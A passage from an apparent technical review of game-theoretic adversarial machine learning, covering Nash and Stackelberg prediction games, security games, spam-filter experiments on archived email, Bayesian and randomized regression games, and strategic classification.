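The ranking of the two models reverses if the opponent only wants to cause errors. If such an attacker can move $x$ by up to 0.366, the distance the generator moved it in equilibrium, it lowers $x$ to 0.634 against $w=0.732$. This adds to the error the model already makes because the learner chose $w$ for a different opponent.

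| Squared error | $w=1$ | $w=0.732$ |
|---|---|---|
| Data unchanged | 0 | 0.072 |
| Generator wants a prediction of 2 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Attacker wants the largest error, shift up to 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.287 |

The equilibrium weight of 0.732 can outperform $w=1$ even if the learner does not know the generator's goal exactly. If the generator actually wants a prediction of $t$, its response leads to a prediction of $(w^2t+2w)/(w^2+2)$, and the equilibrium weight gives a smaller squared error than $w=1$ for every $t$ above about 1.39. If the generator wants a prediction of 0, however, the squared error is 0.179 with the equilibrium weight and 0.111 with $w=1$.

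The equation for $w$ has another solution, $w=-1-\sqrt3\approx-2.732$, where the generator chooses $\dot x\approx-0.366$. The prediction, which is the product of the two, is again 1, so the learner's error is zero, but the generator's cost is 4.73 instead of 1.27. A third Nash equilibrium has $w=-1$ and $\dot x=0$. The prediction is then 0 whatever weight the learner chooses, so the squared error is 1 and changing the weight cannot reduce it.

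With these additional equilibria, the learner and generator may play strategies from different equilibria. If the learner uses $w=0.732$ and the generator plays −0.366, the prediction is −0.268 and the squared error is 1.61. If the learner uses $w=-2.732$ and the generator plays 1.366, the prediction is −3.73 and the squared error is 22.4. Brückner points out that the leader's loss is the same in all Stackelberg equilibria but may differ between Nash equilibria. In this example, a leader would never choose $w=-1$, since either of the other two weights reduces its error to zero.

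Adding a regulariser $\frac{\rho_L}{2}w^2$ to the learner's loss removes the additional equilibria once $\rho_L$ exceeds about 0.207. At $\rho_L=0.25$, the only equilibrium has $w=0.687$ and a squared error of 0.004, so the regularisation that ensures uniqueness reduces accuracy very little. The 2012 uniqueness theorem requires much stronger regularisation. The generator's transformation cost corresponds to $\rho_G=4$, and if the allowed actions include a prediction of 0, $\rho_L$ must exceed at least 2.25.

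### What each solution guarantees

The worst-case model guarantees the learner a loss of at most $V$, whatever the generator wants, as long as the generator stays within the allowed changes. The bound holds even if the generator acts at random or makes mistakes.

The learner's cost is also at most $V$ in both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, the learner would otherwise do better by switching to the worst-case model. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the bound holds because the most harmful of the generator's best responses cannot be worse than the most harmful of all its actions. But both bounds assume that the generator acts as the equilibrium predicts. In the regression example with shifts of up to 0.366, $V$ is 0.134. The equilibrium model's error is 0 if the generator acts as predicted, but can reach 0.287 if it does not.

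If the learner has misjudged the generator's goal, only the limits on what the generator can do bound the learner's loss, because the definition of an equilibrium sets no bound. Brückner and Scheffer therefore recommend the Stackelberg solution over worst-case training only if the learner can assume that the generator minimises a known cost function. Experiments with image classifiers, described later, measured the harm from a wrong assumption about the attacker.

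Worst-case training can also fail if the learner misjudges the set of allowed changes. In the regression example, a generator who wants a prediction of 10 moves $x$ from 1 to 4 when the learner uses $w=1$, for a squared error of 9. A bound calculated for shifts below 1 does not cover this move. The weight 0.732, which the learner chose for a generator that wants a prediction of 2, has an error of only 2.86 against the same generator that wants 10. Which method is better depends on whether the learner knows more about what the generator wants or about how far it can move the data.

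### Security games

In some non-zero-sum games, a player can find its Nash strategy from the opponent's payoffs alone. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) studied games in which a defender randomly assigns a few guards to many targets and an attacker picks one target. Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used software based on such games. The two players may value the targets differently, so the games need not be zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Nash strategies are still exactly its minimax strategies, meaning those that minimize the attacker's highest possible payoff.

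The result depends on the assumption that guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Let $a_i$ be the probability of an attack on target $i$ and $q_i$ the probability that a guard covers it. If the attacker chooses target $i$, a guard there raises the defender's payoff by $\Delta_{L,i}$ and lowers the attacker's by $\Delta_{G,i}$. The defender maximises $\sum_i a_iq_i\Delta_{L,i}$. In a zero-sum game with the same attacker, it would maximise $\sum_i a_iq_i\Delta_{G,i}$. Replacing each $a_i$ in the second sum with a probability proportional to $a_i\Delta_{L,i}/\Delta_{G,i}$ makes that sum proportional to the first, so the same defender strategies maximise both. Since both $\Delta$s are positive, the new probabilities are valid and the attacker still attacks the same targets. Every Nash equilibrium of the security game therefore corresponds to an equilibrium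 of the zero-sum game in which the defender plays the same strategy.

This minimax strategy limits the attacker's gain rather than the defender's loss, so it differs from the worst-case choice in the sense used so far. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the difference with three targets and one guard. The attacker gains 1 from hitting an unguarded target and nothing from a guarded one. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing otherwise. In the Nash strategy, the defender guards each target with probability 1/3. To maximize its own worst-case expected gain, the defender would instead guard them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which gives it an expected gain of 6/11 whichever target is attacked.

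In the Nash equilibrium the defender's expected gain is also 6/11, but only if the attacker chooses the targets with the right probabilities. The defender guards the targets equally, which leaves the attacker indifferent between them. If the attacker always chooses the target where the defender gains least, the defender's expected gain falls to 1/3, whereas the worst-case strategy guarantees an expected gain of 6/11. A defender who can commit to a strategy can expect almost 1 by drawing the attack to the target where it gains most, which it does by guarding that target slightly less than the others.

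The example is not strategically zero-sum, so the theorem covers games outside Moulin and Vial's class. Korzhyk and colleagues also proved that any defender strategy from one Nash equilibrium forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy from another, so the mismatches in the regression example cannot occur here. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it, then every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender can then use a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

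That last result can fail when the attacker hits several targets at once. In one example with two attacks, a defender who moves first guards a sensitive target with probability 2/3 to deter an attack on it. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender leaves that target unguarded because a guard there would hardly reduce the damage. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of the games, even where guards had to cover fixed groups of targets. This happened much more often with two or three attacks.

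Spam filtering does not meet the conditions of these theorems. A sender changes many emails at once, and both players benefit when the filter gives a legitimate message a lower score.

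## The spam-filter experiments of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer tested their Stackelberg equilibrium filters on archived email. Brückner and colleagues did the same with their Nash equilibrium filters in 2012. Brückner reported both sets of experiments again in his thesis, with some changes to the comparison methods.

### Training on old mail, testing on newer mail

The experiments used four collections of email sorted by date:

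| Collection | Emails | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 | Mail from an email service provider |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 | Public mailing lists, plus spam from an address that exists to attract it |
| Private | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 | The researchers' own mail and newsletters |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April to July 2007 | All mail delivered to one server |

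Spam makes up between 65% and 77% of each collection. In the 2011 experiments, Brückner and Scheffer set aside the oldest 4,000 emails of a collection, drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from them at random, and trained every method on those 400. They split the rest of the collection by date into 20 slices and scored each filter on each slice. They did this 20 times, with a new training sample each time. The 2012 experiments largely followed the same plan.

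The score is the F-measure, which combines two rates. Precision $P$ is the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall $R$ is the share of spam that the filter blocks. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A filter that blocks 90 of 100 spam messages and also 10 legitimate ones has a precision and a recall of 0.9, so its F-measure is also 0.9. The F-measure ignores how much legitimate mail gets through, so a filter that blocks everything can score well when most of the mail is spam. At the spam rates in these four collections, such a filter would score between 0.79 and 0.87. For this reason, Benfield and colleagues used a symmetric measure in their own tests, which is zero for a filter that never delivers a legitimate message.

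Brückner and his co-authors also gave every email the same cost factor, because they had no information about what each message was worth to either side. The experiments therefore did not test the effect of unequal cost factors.

### A simulated sender

Because they could not be certain that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues built an opponent that does. The learner received 400 emails from the oldest part of a collection, and the simulated sender received a different 400 from the same part. The sender then computed the equilibrium change for its own sample. An ordinary filter and a Nash filter each classified that sample with and without the change. The table gives the average F-measures of logistic regression and Nash logistic regression over 100 repetitions:

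| Collection | Unchanged mail: ordinary | Unchanged mail: Nash | Changed mail: ordinary | Changed mail: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the sender's change lowers the ordinary filter's score by 0.045 but barely affects the Nash filter's score. The Nash filter is better on changed mail in all four collections, and the differences are statistically significant.

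The Nash filter does worse when the sender changes nothing. On the provider's mail it scores 0.033 lower in that case, and only 0.013 higher when the sender plays the equilibrium. Its average score is therefore higher only if the probability of the equilibrium change is above about 72%. On the mailing lists the threshold is 14%, because the Nash filter loses so little there when the sender changes nothing.

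On the provider's mail, the Nash support vector machine scored 0.939 with and without the change, while the ordinary support vector machine fell from 0.955 to 0.928. On TREC 2007, the Nash version scored slightly higher even on unchanged mail, at 0.981 against 0.979.

The simulated sender has exactly the cost function that the learner assumed, so the test favours the Nash filter, just as the tests of Dalvi and colleagues favoured theirs. But the test also helps the ordinary filter, because the sender's change is a best response to a Nash filter. A sender who knew that the learner was using plain logistic regression might have done more damage.

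### Results on later mail

For the tests on real later mail, the researchers compared the methods two at a time on every slice with a paired t-test. This test takes the 20 differences in score, one for each training sample, and checks whether their average is too large to put down to chance, here at the 5% level. A significant difference counts as a win for the better method. Four collections with 20 slices each give 80 comparisons for every pair of methods:

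| First method | Second method | Wins | Losses | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | Stackelberg, linear loss | 23 | 10 | 47 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | Logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | Worst-case classifier, words scaled | 30 | 18 | 32 |
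| Nash logistic regression | Worst-case classifier, words scaled | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Nash logistic regression | Worst-case classifier, words deleted | 57 | 5 | 18 |

The last row comes from the 2012 paper and the others from the 2011 paper. The worst-case classifier is Teo and colleagues' support vector machine for invariances.

The comparison in the first row is the cleanest test of whether the generator's goal matters. Both filters use the same loss and regulariser for the learner, the same cost factors and the same order of moves, but they differ in the loss they attribute to the generator. Both generators aim to lower the score of spam, but the worst-case generator also aims to get legitimate mail blocked, while the other aims to get it delivered. The version with the linear loss, whose generator also aims to get all mail delivered, beat the worst-case version by 46 to 17, so the advantage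 doesn't seem to depend on the exact shape of the generator's loss.

Even in this comparison, the two versions differ in more than the goal. Brückner and Scheffer solved the worst-case version by a different method and limited each change instead of penalizing it. Some of the 48 wins may come from the solver or the limit.

The other comparisons with worst-case training are harder to interpret. The classifier for invariances uses the hinge loss, leaves legitimate mail unchanged and limits the number of words that the sender can alter. Its results also depend heavily on the kind of alteration. In 2011, with an adversary that scales word counts, this classifier beat logistic regression by 41 to 3 and lost to the Stackelberg filter by only 30 to 18. In the thesis, Brückner used the version that only deletes words, and it lost to the Stackelberg filter by 56 to 1. The deletion version also lost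 to an ordinary support vector machine, by 30 to 20. The 57 wins of Nash logistic regression in the 2012 paper are therefore wins over a fairly weak form of worst-case training.

The ordinary methods also reversed rank between the two papers. On the same four collections, the support vector machine lost to logistic regression by 44 to 6 in the 2011 paper and won by 40 to 2 in the 2012 paper. Training details, such as how the researchers chose the regularisers, presumably affect these tallies strongly. The tallies also don't measure the size of each difference, and neighbouring slices aren't independent evidence, because the same 20 filters classify all of them.

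Nash logistic regression and the Stackelberg filter performed about equally well overall. But 30 of the 80 tests comparing them were significant, so each method probably has a real advantage on some of the mail. Only about four would be significant by chance if the methods were equally good on every slice. In theory, the Stackelberg learner has an advantage because the sender responds to the filter the learner has released. Archived mail does not change in response to a filter, so this experiment could not have measured that advantage.

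### Where the gains were small

On TREC 2007, all the methods performed about equally well. Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, say the messages were delivered between 8 April and 6 July 2007. They count 75,419 messages, slightly fewer than the two papers do. At an even rate, the first 4,000 would have arrived in under five days, and the last test messages not until three months later. Brückner and Scheffer believe that the mail hardly changed in that time. The simulated test supports this, since the Nash filters beat the ordinary ones on this collection when a program altered the mail.

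The gains also shrank as the researchers increased the training sample from 50 to 3,200 emails from the provider, and the ordinary filters caught up. The game models had their clearest lead on small samples, although the Stackelberg version with worst-case loss did not significantly beat the ordinary methods. The gains may shrink because part of the benefit comes from relying less on any single word. A filter trained on the assumption that its strongest words will disappear spreads its weight over more words, which helps most when it has only 50 or 100 emails to learn from.

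The game models also take much longer to train, up to 150 times as long for the Nash line search. The Stackelberg version with linear loss was the fastest of them. Brückner points out that real spam filters learn from millions of emails with hundreds of thousands of features, and that some of his methods cannot be applied directly at that scale. A large provider would therefore need the most computing time and might benefit the least.

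The strength of the transformation cost, $\rho_G$, was hard to choose because held-out mail gave almost no information about it. Brückner and colleagues therefore used fixed values that did well on the held-out mail for many settings of $\rho_L$. Once $\rho_G$ was fixed, they could estimate $\rho_L$ quite well. For the worst-case classifier, they used the same procedure and allowed 25 deleted words per spam message.

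In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer had less information for choosing the regularisers. They used cross-validation, training on four fifths of the 400 emails and testing the filter on the remaining fifth. All 400 come from the same early period, before any sender could have reacted to the filter, so good results on them are weak evidence of how much spam will later change.

### How much mail the models rewrite

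These models let honest senders rewrite their mail to get past the filter, although hardly any do so in practice, except perhaps the senders of newsletters. Brückner and colleagues therefore counted the words that the generator adds and deletes in equilibrium. Since the models allow fractions of a word, the counts are sums of fractions. On the provider's mail, the averages per message were:

| Model | Legitimate: added | Legitimate: deleted | Spam: added | Spam: deleted |
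|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 0.7 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 31.2 |
| Nash support vector machine | 0.4 | 0.5 | 17.9 | 23.8 |
| Worst-case classifier, words deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.8 |

In the other three collections, the two Nash models added or deleted at most 0.4 words per legitimate message, because most legitimate mail already gets through. They therefore came close to the realistic pattern without any rule against rewriting legitimate mail.

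The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss behaves the same way, and the changes shrink as $\rho_G$ grows. At $\rho_G=4$, the generator adds 1.4 words to a legitimate message and deletes 1.6, compared with 14.6 and 17.6 for spam. At $\rho_G=64$, it leaves legitimate mail unchanged but still adds 7.1 words to each spam message and deletes 8.7. At $\rho_G=1{,}024$, it makes fewer than two changes to a spam message.

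These counts describe changes that the models predicted. None of the experiments compared them with the changes spammers later made, although the collections contain the later spam.

### Why the later mail was different

The spammers whose messages are in these collections faced the filters in use at the time and never saw the ones in the experiments. Nobody observed whether the spammers were playing an equilibrium against any filter. A better score on later mail is therefore evidence that a filter can handle changes in the mail, whatever their cause.

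Brückner's thesis suggests another possible cause, a change in the products that spam advertises. He tested methods that use 400 unlabelled emails from each later slice to give more weight to the training emails that resemble them. On three of the four collections, these methods did not significantly improve on ordinary logistic regression. He explains that old spam might advertise watches and new spam drugs, in which case reweighting the watch advertisements would not help. The prediction game assumes instead that spammers rewrite old messages to get past a filter.

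A recent experiment makes this explanation harder to dismiss. In *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained filters on 500 emails from one of four public collections and tested them on all four, with ten random samples for each. One of their methods was the 2011 Stackelberg procedure. For every training collection and both losses they tried, it had a higher average accuracy than an ordinary classifier with the same loss. When trained on the TREC 2006 collection with the hinge loss, for example, the Stackelberg filter averaged 85.1% and the ordinary classifier 81.0%. The Stackelberg filter was worse on TREC 2006 itself (93.1% against 95.4%) but much better on Ling-Spam (89.0% against 75.5%).

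The collections differed because their messages came from different places, not because spammers had reacted to a filter. If a Stackelberg filter handles such differences better, its wins on later mail in 2011 may be due as much to general robustness as to a correct model of what spammers want. General robustness is less likely to explain the 48 wins against 9, because the worst-case version also trains against altered mail.

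The age of the data is a separate problem. The newest email in the 2011 and 2012 experiments dates from April 2010, and later tests of the 2011 method have not used newer mail. The newest emails that Benfield and colleagues used are from 2007, as are the newest that Cao and colleagues used.

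## Unknown goals, random strategies and order of play, 2013 to 2021

The prediction games of 2009 to 2012 have one learner, who knows the data generator's costs. Neither player randomizes, and they move in a fixed order. Real spammers keep their costs private, send the same campaign to many providers at once, and may rewrite it faster or slower than the providers retrain their filters. From 2013 on, researchers relaxed these assumptions, usually one at a time.

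### A distribution over the generator's costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, studied a learner who has only a probability distribution over the parameters of the generator's goal. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, restate the game and extend it. The learner fits a linear regression, and the generator wants the prediction for data point $i$ to be $z_i$. With squared losses, the generator's cost is

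$$\theta_G(w,\dot x,c_G)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{G,i}\big(w^{\top}\dot x_i-z_i\big)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2$$

The generator knows its cost factors $c_G$. The learner knows only a prior $q$, which assigns probabilities to their possible values. A strategy for the generator is therefore a rule $\sigma$ that gives a changed data set for every possible $c_G$. A Bayesian equilibrium is a pair $(w^*,\sigma^*)$ with

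$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\theta_L(w^*,\sigma^*(c_G))\big]\le\mathbb{E}_q\big[\theta_L(w,\sigma^*(c_G))\big]\quad\text{for every }w$$

$$\theta_G\big(w^*,\sigma^*(c_G),c_G\big)\le\theta_G\big(w^*,\dot x,c_G\big)\quad\text{for every }\dot x\text{ and }c_G$$

The learner minimises its average cost over the prior, while every possible generator minimises its own cost. If the prior puts all its weight on one value, these choices form a Nash equilibrium.

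The generator's best response has a closed form:

$$\dot x_i=x_i-\frac{c_{G,i}\,(w^{\top}x_i-z_i)}{1+c_{G,i}\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Each data point moves along $w$, as in the 2011 Stackelberg game. This move divides the gap between the prediction and the target by $1+c_{G,i}\|w\|^2$, so a generator who cares more about its target brings the prediction closer to it.

Take the earlier regression example, where $x=1$, the true value is 1 and the generator wants a prediction of 2. Suppose $c_G$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A learner who knew the value of $c_G$ would choose $w=1$ when it is 0 and $w=0.5$ when it is 2, and would make no error. A learner who doesn't know it plays $w=0.608$ in equilibrium, with an expected squared error of 0.097. Ordinary training gives $w=1$ and an expected squared error of 0.222.

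Uncertainty about the generator works like an extra regulariser. The learner's expected error splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\dot x-1)^2\big]=\big(w\,\mathbb{E}[\dot x]-1\big)^2+w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\dot x)$$

The less the learner knows about where the data will move, the more a large weight raises its expected loss. In the example, uncertainty about $c_G$ also removes unwanted equilibria. If $c_G$ were certain to be 1, its average value, the game would have three Nash equilibria, with weights of 0.618, −0.5 and −1.618. The game has only one when $c_G$ is uncertain.

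Großhans and colleagues gave conditions for a unique Bayesian equilibrium with squared losses. Guo and colleagues extended these to other convex, smooth losses, such as the logistic loss. They require closed, bounded and convex action sets, together with Rosen's monotonicity condition averaged over the prior. For any two different pairs $(w,\sigma)$ and $(w',\sigma')$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\big(\nabla_w\theta_L-\nabla_w\theta_L'\big)^{\top}(w-w')+\big(\nabla_{\dot x}\theta_G-\nabla_{\dot x}\theta_G'\big)^{\top}(\sigma-\sigma')\Big]>0$$

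where the primes mark slopes at the second pair. A generator may thus violate the inequality for some cost factors as long as the average stays positive.

If $c_G$ has $K$ possible values, the equilibrium contains $K$ changed data sets, so the number of unknowns grows with $K$. With 400 emails, 1,000 features and ten values, there are about four million. One algorithm by Guo and colleagues updates the data set for a single, randomly drawn value at each step, so the work per step doesn't depend on $K$. Under a stronger version of the monotonicity condition, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

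Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian equilibrium with the Nash strategy, the worst-case strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues later compared the 2013 algorithm with a new one on Spambase, a public email collection. They drew 500 emails for training and 500 for testing, repeated this ten times, and sampled 500 sets of cost factors for each test. The new algorithm had the lowest error. The Nash strategy, which replaces the prior with its average, and ridge regression, which penalises large weights, did fairly well when the prior had a small variance and badly when it had a large one, as one would expect from the variance term above.

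The comparison has two weaknesses. The simulated generator drew its costs from the same prior that the learner assumed, so the test does not show what happens if the prior is wrong. The new algorithm also solves a slightly different game. It inserts the generator's reply into the learner's cost and minimises over $w$, so the learner takes into account how the reply changes with the model. That is the Stackelberg problem with an uncertain follower, whereas the definition of a Bayesian equilibrium holds $\sigma^*$ fixed. In the one-point example, a learner who commits chooses 0.625 instead of 0.608 and lowers its expected error by only about half a percent, but the difference could be larger on 500 emails.

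In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), Loiseau and Roussillon applied the Bayesian approach to classification and let the defender choose any kind of classifier. They say that earlier work had overlooked the attacker's unknown objective, although Großhans and colleagues had treated it for regression in 2013. Researchers have since applied the same idea to neural networks.

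### The objection to common knowledge

A Bayesian equilibrium still assumes much shared knowledge. To reply to $w^*$ without seeing it, the generator must predict what the learner will do, which requires knowing the learner's costs and prior. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object to such assumptions, which game theorists call common knowledge. They argue that a defence should not depend on each side knowing the other's parameters, because attackers hide their goals and resources.

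They do not dispute that defenders need to anticipate attacks. In one example, an attacker adds one innocent word to each spam message in Spambase. The accuracy of a naive Bayes filter falls from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it misses rises from 19% to 50%, although that second figure varied widely between repetitions.

Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, computes a decision for one side instead of an equilibrium for both. The defender writes down probability distributions for the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs. A program draws many possible attackers from these distributions and finds the best attack for each. The frequencies of these attacks serve as a forecast, and the defender takes the action with the highest expected utility under it. A spam filter using this method would assign probabilities to many possible sender plans, whereas Dalvi and colleagues assumed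 a single plan.

In the regression example, suppose the learner expects the generator to prepare for an ordinary model with $w=1$. It then forecasts that $x$ will stay at 1 or move to 5/3, with equal probability, and its best reply is $w=0.706$. This reply assumes that the generator doesn't know the learner's weight. The pair of actions is not an equilibrium, because the generator with $c_G=2$ would move $x$ to about 1.92 if it knew the weight.

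Since the defender isn't looking for an equilibrium, it doesn't matter whether the game has one or several. The difficulty is instead in modeling the attacker's beliefs. The attacker may also be forecasting the defender, so the defender needs a distribution over what the attacker believes about the defender, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that modeling such beliefs explicitly can lead to an infinite hierarchy of decision problems. An analyst has to cut the hierarchy off at some level, and the answer may depend on which level.

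### Random filters and random attacks

Spammers insert random dictionary words, and malware writers pad their code with random strings. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* extends the Nash prediction game to let both players randomise. The learner chooses a probability distribution over filters, the generator chooses one over changed data sets, and each minimises its expected cost.

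Such a game has at least one Nash equilibrium under fairly weak conditions. Each player chooses the parameters of a distribution, such as its mean and standard deviation, from a set that must be convex and compact. The expected costs must be continuous, and each player's expected cost must be quasi-convex in that player's own parameters, meaning that the parameters with a cost below any given level form a convex set.

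The condition for a unique equilibrium resembles the one of 2012:

$$(\rho_L\lambda_L+h_L)(\rho_G\lambda_G+h_G)>\tau$$

Here $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_G$ are the smallest curvatures of the expected regularisers, and $h_L$ and $h_G$ are those of the expected losses, each measured in the player's own parameters. Each expected loss has a matrix of mixed derivatives, which describes how a player's slope changes with the opponent's choice. The constant $\tau$ is the largest squared factor by which the average of the two matrices can stretch a vector. It is zero if the losses are exact opposites, as in the 2012 theorem, but the players' losses no longer need equal curvature.

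The researchers then gave up this guarantee in their own method. They used a support vector machine whose regulariser does not penalise the constant term and so isn't strongly convex. Penalising the constant would have made it strongly convex, but they argued against requiring uniqueness at all, because the condition usually calls for stronger regularisation. A heavily regularised attacker changes the data little, and a learner who trains against it draws too loose a boundary around legitimate data. This departs from Brückner and colleagues, who thought a Nash strategy was rational only if the equilibrium is unique. The argument justifies the filter by its robustness to attacks in general rather than by the claim that the attacker will play the matching equilibrium strategy.

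Randomising is meant to help by hiding the filter. Suppose a spammer with the loss $[1+f]_+$ lowers a message's score to −1. The loss is zero against a known filter. If the score instead varies around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected loss is 0.40. To reduce it to 0.08, the spammer has to bring the average score down to −2, which takes more changes to the message.

However, this uncertainty also raises the learner's own expected loss, and in this game the learner has no reason to randomise. Both players' losses are convex, so a bad draw raises a player's loss more than an equally good draw lowers it. Each player's expected loss rises with its own standard deviations, whatever the other player does, so its best response is always the smallest spread the rules allow. The experiments allowed variances from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ for each weight and from $10^{-3}$ to 0.5 for each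 feature, so in equilibrium both variances are at their minimum and the players are almost deterministic. Conitzer's leader gained from randomising only because it committed to the probabilities before the sender moved.

The experiments compared the new filter with an ordinary support vector machine, the Nash support vector machine of 2012 and the worst-case classifier of Teo and colleagues. For spam, the researchers took 1,000 training emails and about 2,000 test emails from TREC 2007, with 1,000 word features. For malware in PDF files, they collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files and used 114 keywords as features. They also tested pairs of handwritten digits. In each case they set the filter to block 1% of legitimate items. They then measured the share of attacks it detected as a simulated attacker made increasingly large changes, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

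Without an attack, all four methods detected almost every digit of the attacking class. Under attack, the new filter matched the Nash support vector machine on one pair of digits and the worst-case classifier on the other. On spam and PDF files, the new filter and the worst-case classifier resisted attacks better than the ordinary classifier. The Nash support vector machine did not, although it had done well on later mail in 2012. On unaltered PDF files, the two robust filters detected slightly fewer attacks.

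Secrecy can't explain these results, because the simulated attacker knew the filter perfectly. The researchers attribute them to more even weights, which force an attacker to change more features, but leave open how this evenness relates to randomising. It could come from their method's cap on the average size of every weight, which evens out the weights directly. They chose the cap and every method's other settings by performance against the same simulated attack on held-out data. This favours robust filters but gives little evidence of how they would perform for a provider who doesn't know what attack to expect.

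### Several learners, one attacker

A spammer usually targets several email providers with the same campaign. In *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, $N$ learners choose regression models $w_1,\dots,w_N$ at the same time. An attacker sees all the models and makes one set of changes to the data to use against all the learners. The learners play a Nash game with one another, and together they lead a Stackelberg game against the attacker.

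With $X$ for the table of original features, $y$ for the true values and $z$ for the attacker's targets, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|\dot Xw_j-z\|^2+\rho_G\|\dot X-X\|^2$$

and its best response is

$$\dot X=\Big(\rho_GX+z\sum_jw_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\rho_GI+\sum_jw_jw_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Each learner's cost now depends on everybody's weights through the inverse of a matrix, which makes the game hard to analyse. The researchers replace it with a simpler cost. If $\beta$ is the probability that a data point comes from the attacker, learner $i$ minimises

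$$\|Xw_i-y\|^2+\frac{\beta}{\rho_G^2}\,\|z-y\|^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}(w_j^{\top}w_i)^2$$

The sum penalises a learner for large weights and for weights that point the same way as other learners', since one attack then works against all of them.

One might expect the learners to spread out, but in the only equilibrium of this approximate game, as noted earlier, they all choose the same model. The proof of uniqueness needs no minimum amount of regularisation, only that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The common model is the solution of a single convex problem:

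$$\min_w\ \|Xw-y\|^2+\frac{\beta(N+1)}{2\rho_G^2}\,\|z-y\|^2\,\|w\|^4$$

The factor is $(N+1)/2$ when each learner minimises only its own cost. If the learners agreed on one model to minimise their shared cost, the factor would be $N$ and they would be better protected. With ten learners, the penalty on large weights is 5.5 times that of a single learner, but 10 times would be best for the group. The gap arises because each learner ignores how its own large weights make the attack worse for the others.

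It is less clear how well the simpler cost approximates the real one. The paper derives it as an upper bound, but one step treats the square of a sum as no larger than the sum of the squares, which is false when both terms have the same sign. With one learner, $x=y=1$, $w=2$, $z=11$ and $\rho_G=100$, the squared error after the attack is 1.81, while the supposed bound is 1.16. The final theorem still holds because it adds an unspecified constant that can cover such gaps, but it doesn't establish that the two costs are close. The uniqueness proof is unaffected because it concerns only the approximate game.

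The simpler cost also depends on the distance between $z$ and $y$ but not on its direction. For the one-point example with a true value of 1, $\rho_G=2$ and an attacker on every data point, it gives $w=0.771$ whether the attacker wants a prediction of 2 or of 0. The error after the attack is 0.003 when the target is 2 and 0.165 when it is 0, compared with 0.111 for ordinary training in both cases. The approximation has discarded the knowledge of the attacker's goal that set these games apart from worst-case training. The paper proves that its equilibrium is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem, and reports that the equilibrium models withstood attacks much better than standard regularised regression.

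### People who adapt to a decision rule

In strategic classification, the data generator is the population that the model makes decisions about. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a jury, who publishes a classifier, and a contestant, who may change their features at a cost before the jury classifies them. The contestant wants a favourable decision, while the jury wants the decision to be right for the contestant's original features. This is a Stackelberg prediction game with the learner as leader, and the players' interests coincide whenever the contestant deserves the favourable decision.

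Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 50 points to get a loan, without becoming any more creditworthy. If the bank publishes a threshold of 600, everyone who started at 550 or more gets a loan. If it publishes 650, exactly the people who started at 600 or more get one. The bank then makes no mistakes, but applicants who started between 600 and 650 have to go to the trouble of raising their scores even though they were already creditworthy.

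The same shift of the threshold works for a wider class of cost functions, which Hardt and colleagues call separable. Under these functions, the cost of moving from $x$ to $\dot x$ is $\max\{0,\,b(\dot x)-a(x)\}$, so the single number $b(\dot x)$ measures how hard the features $\dot x$ are to reach. They gave an efficient algorithm for separable costs whose error comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, but finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard for general costs.

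### Who adapts faster

The bank leads only if applicants have time to respond before it changes the rule. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts. In their model, both sides learn over time. If the learner updates its model rarely, people settle on their best response to each version, and the learner leads. If it retrains much faster than people change their behaviour, it has already fitted its model to each change before they make the next one, so the people lead and the learner follows.

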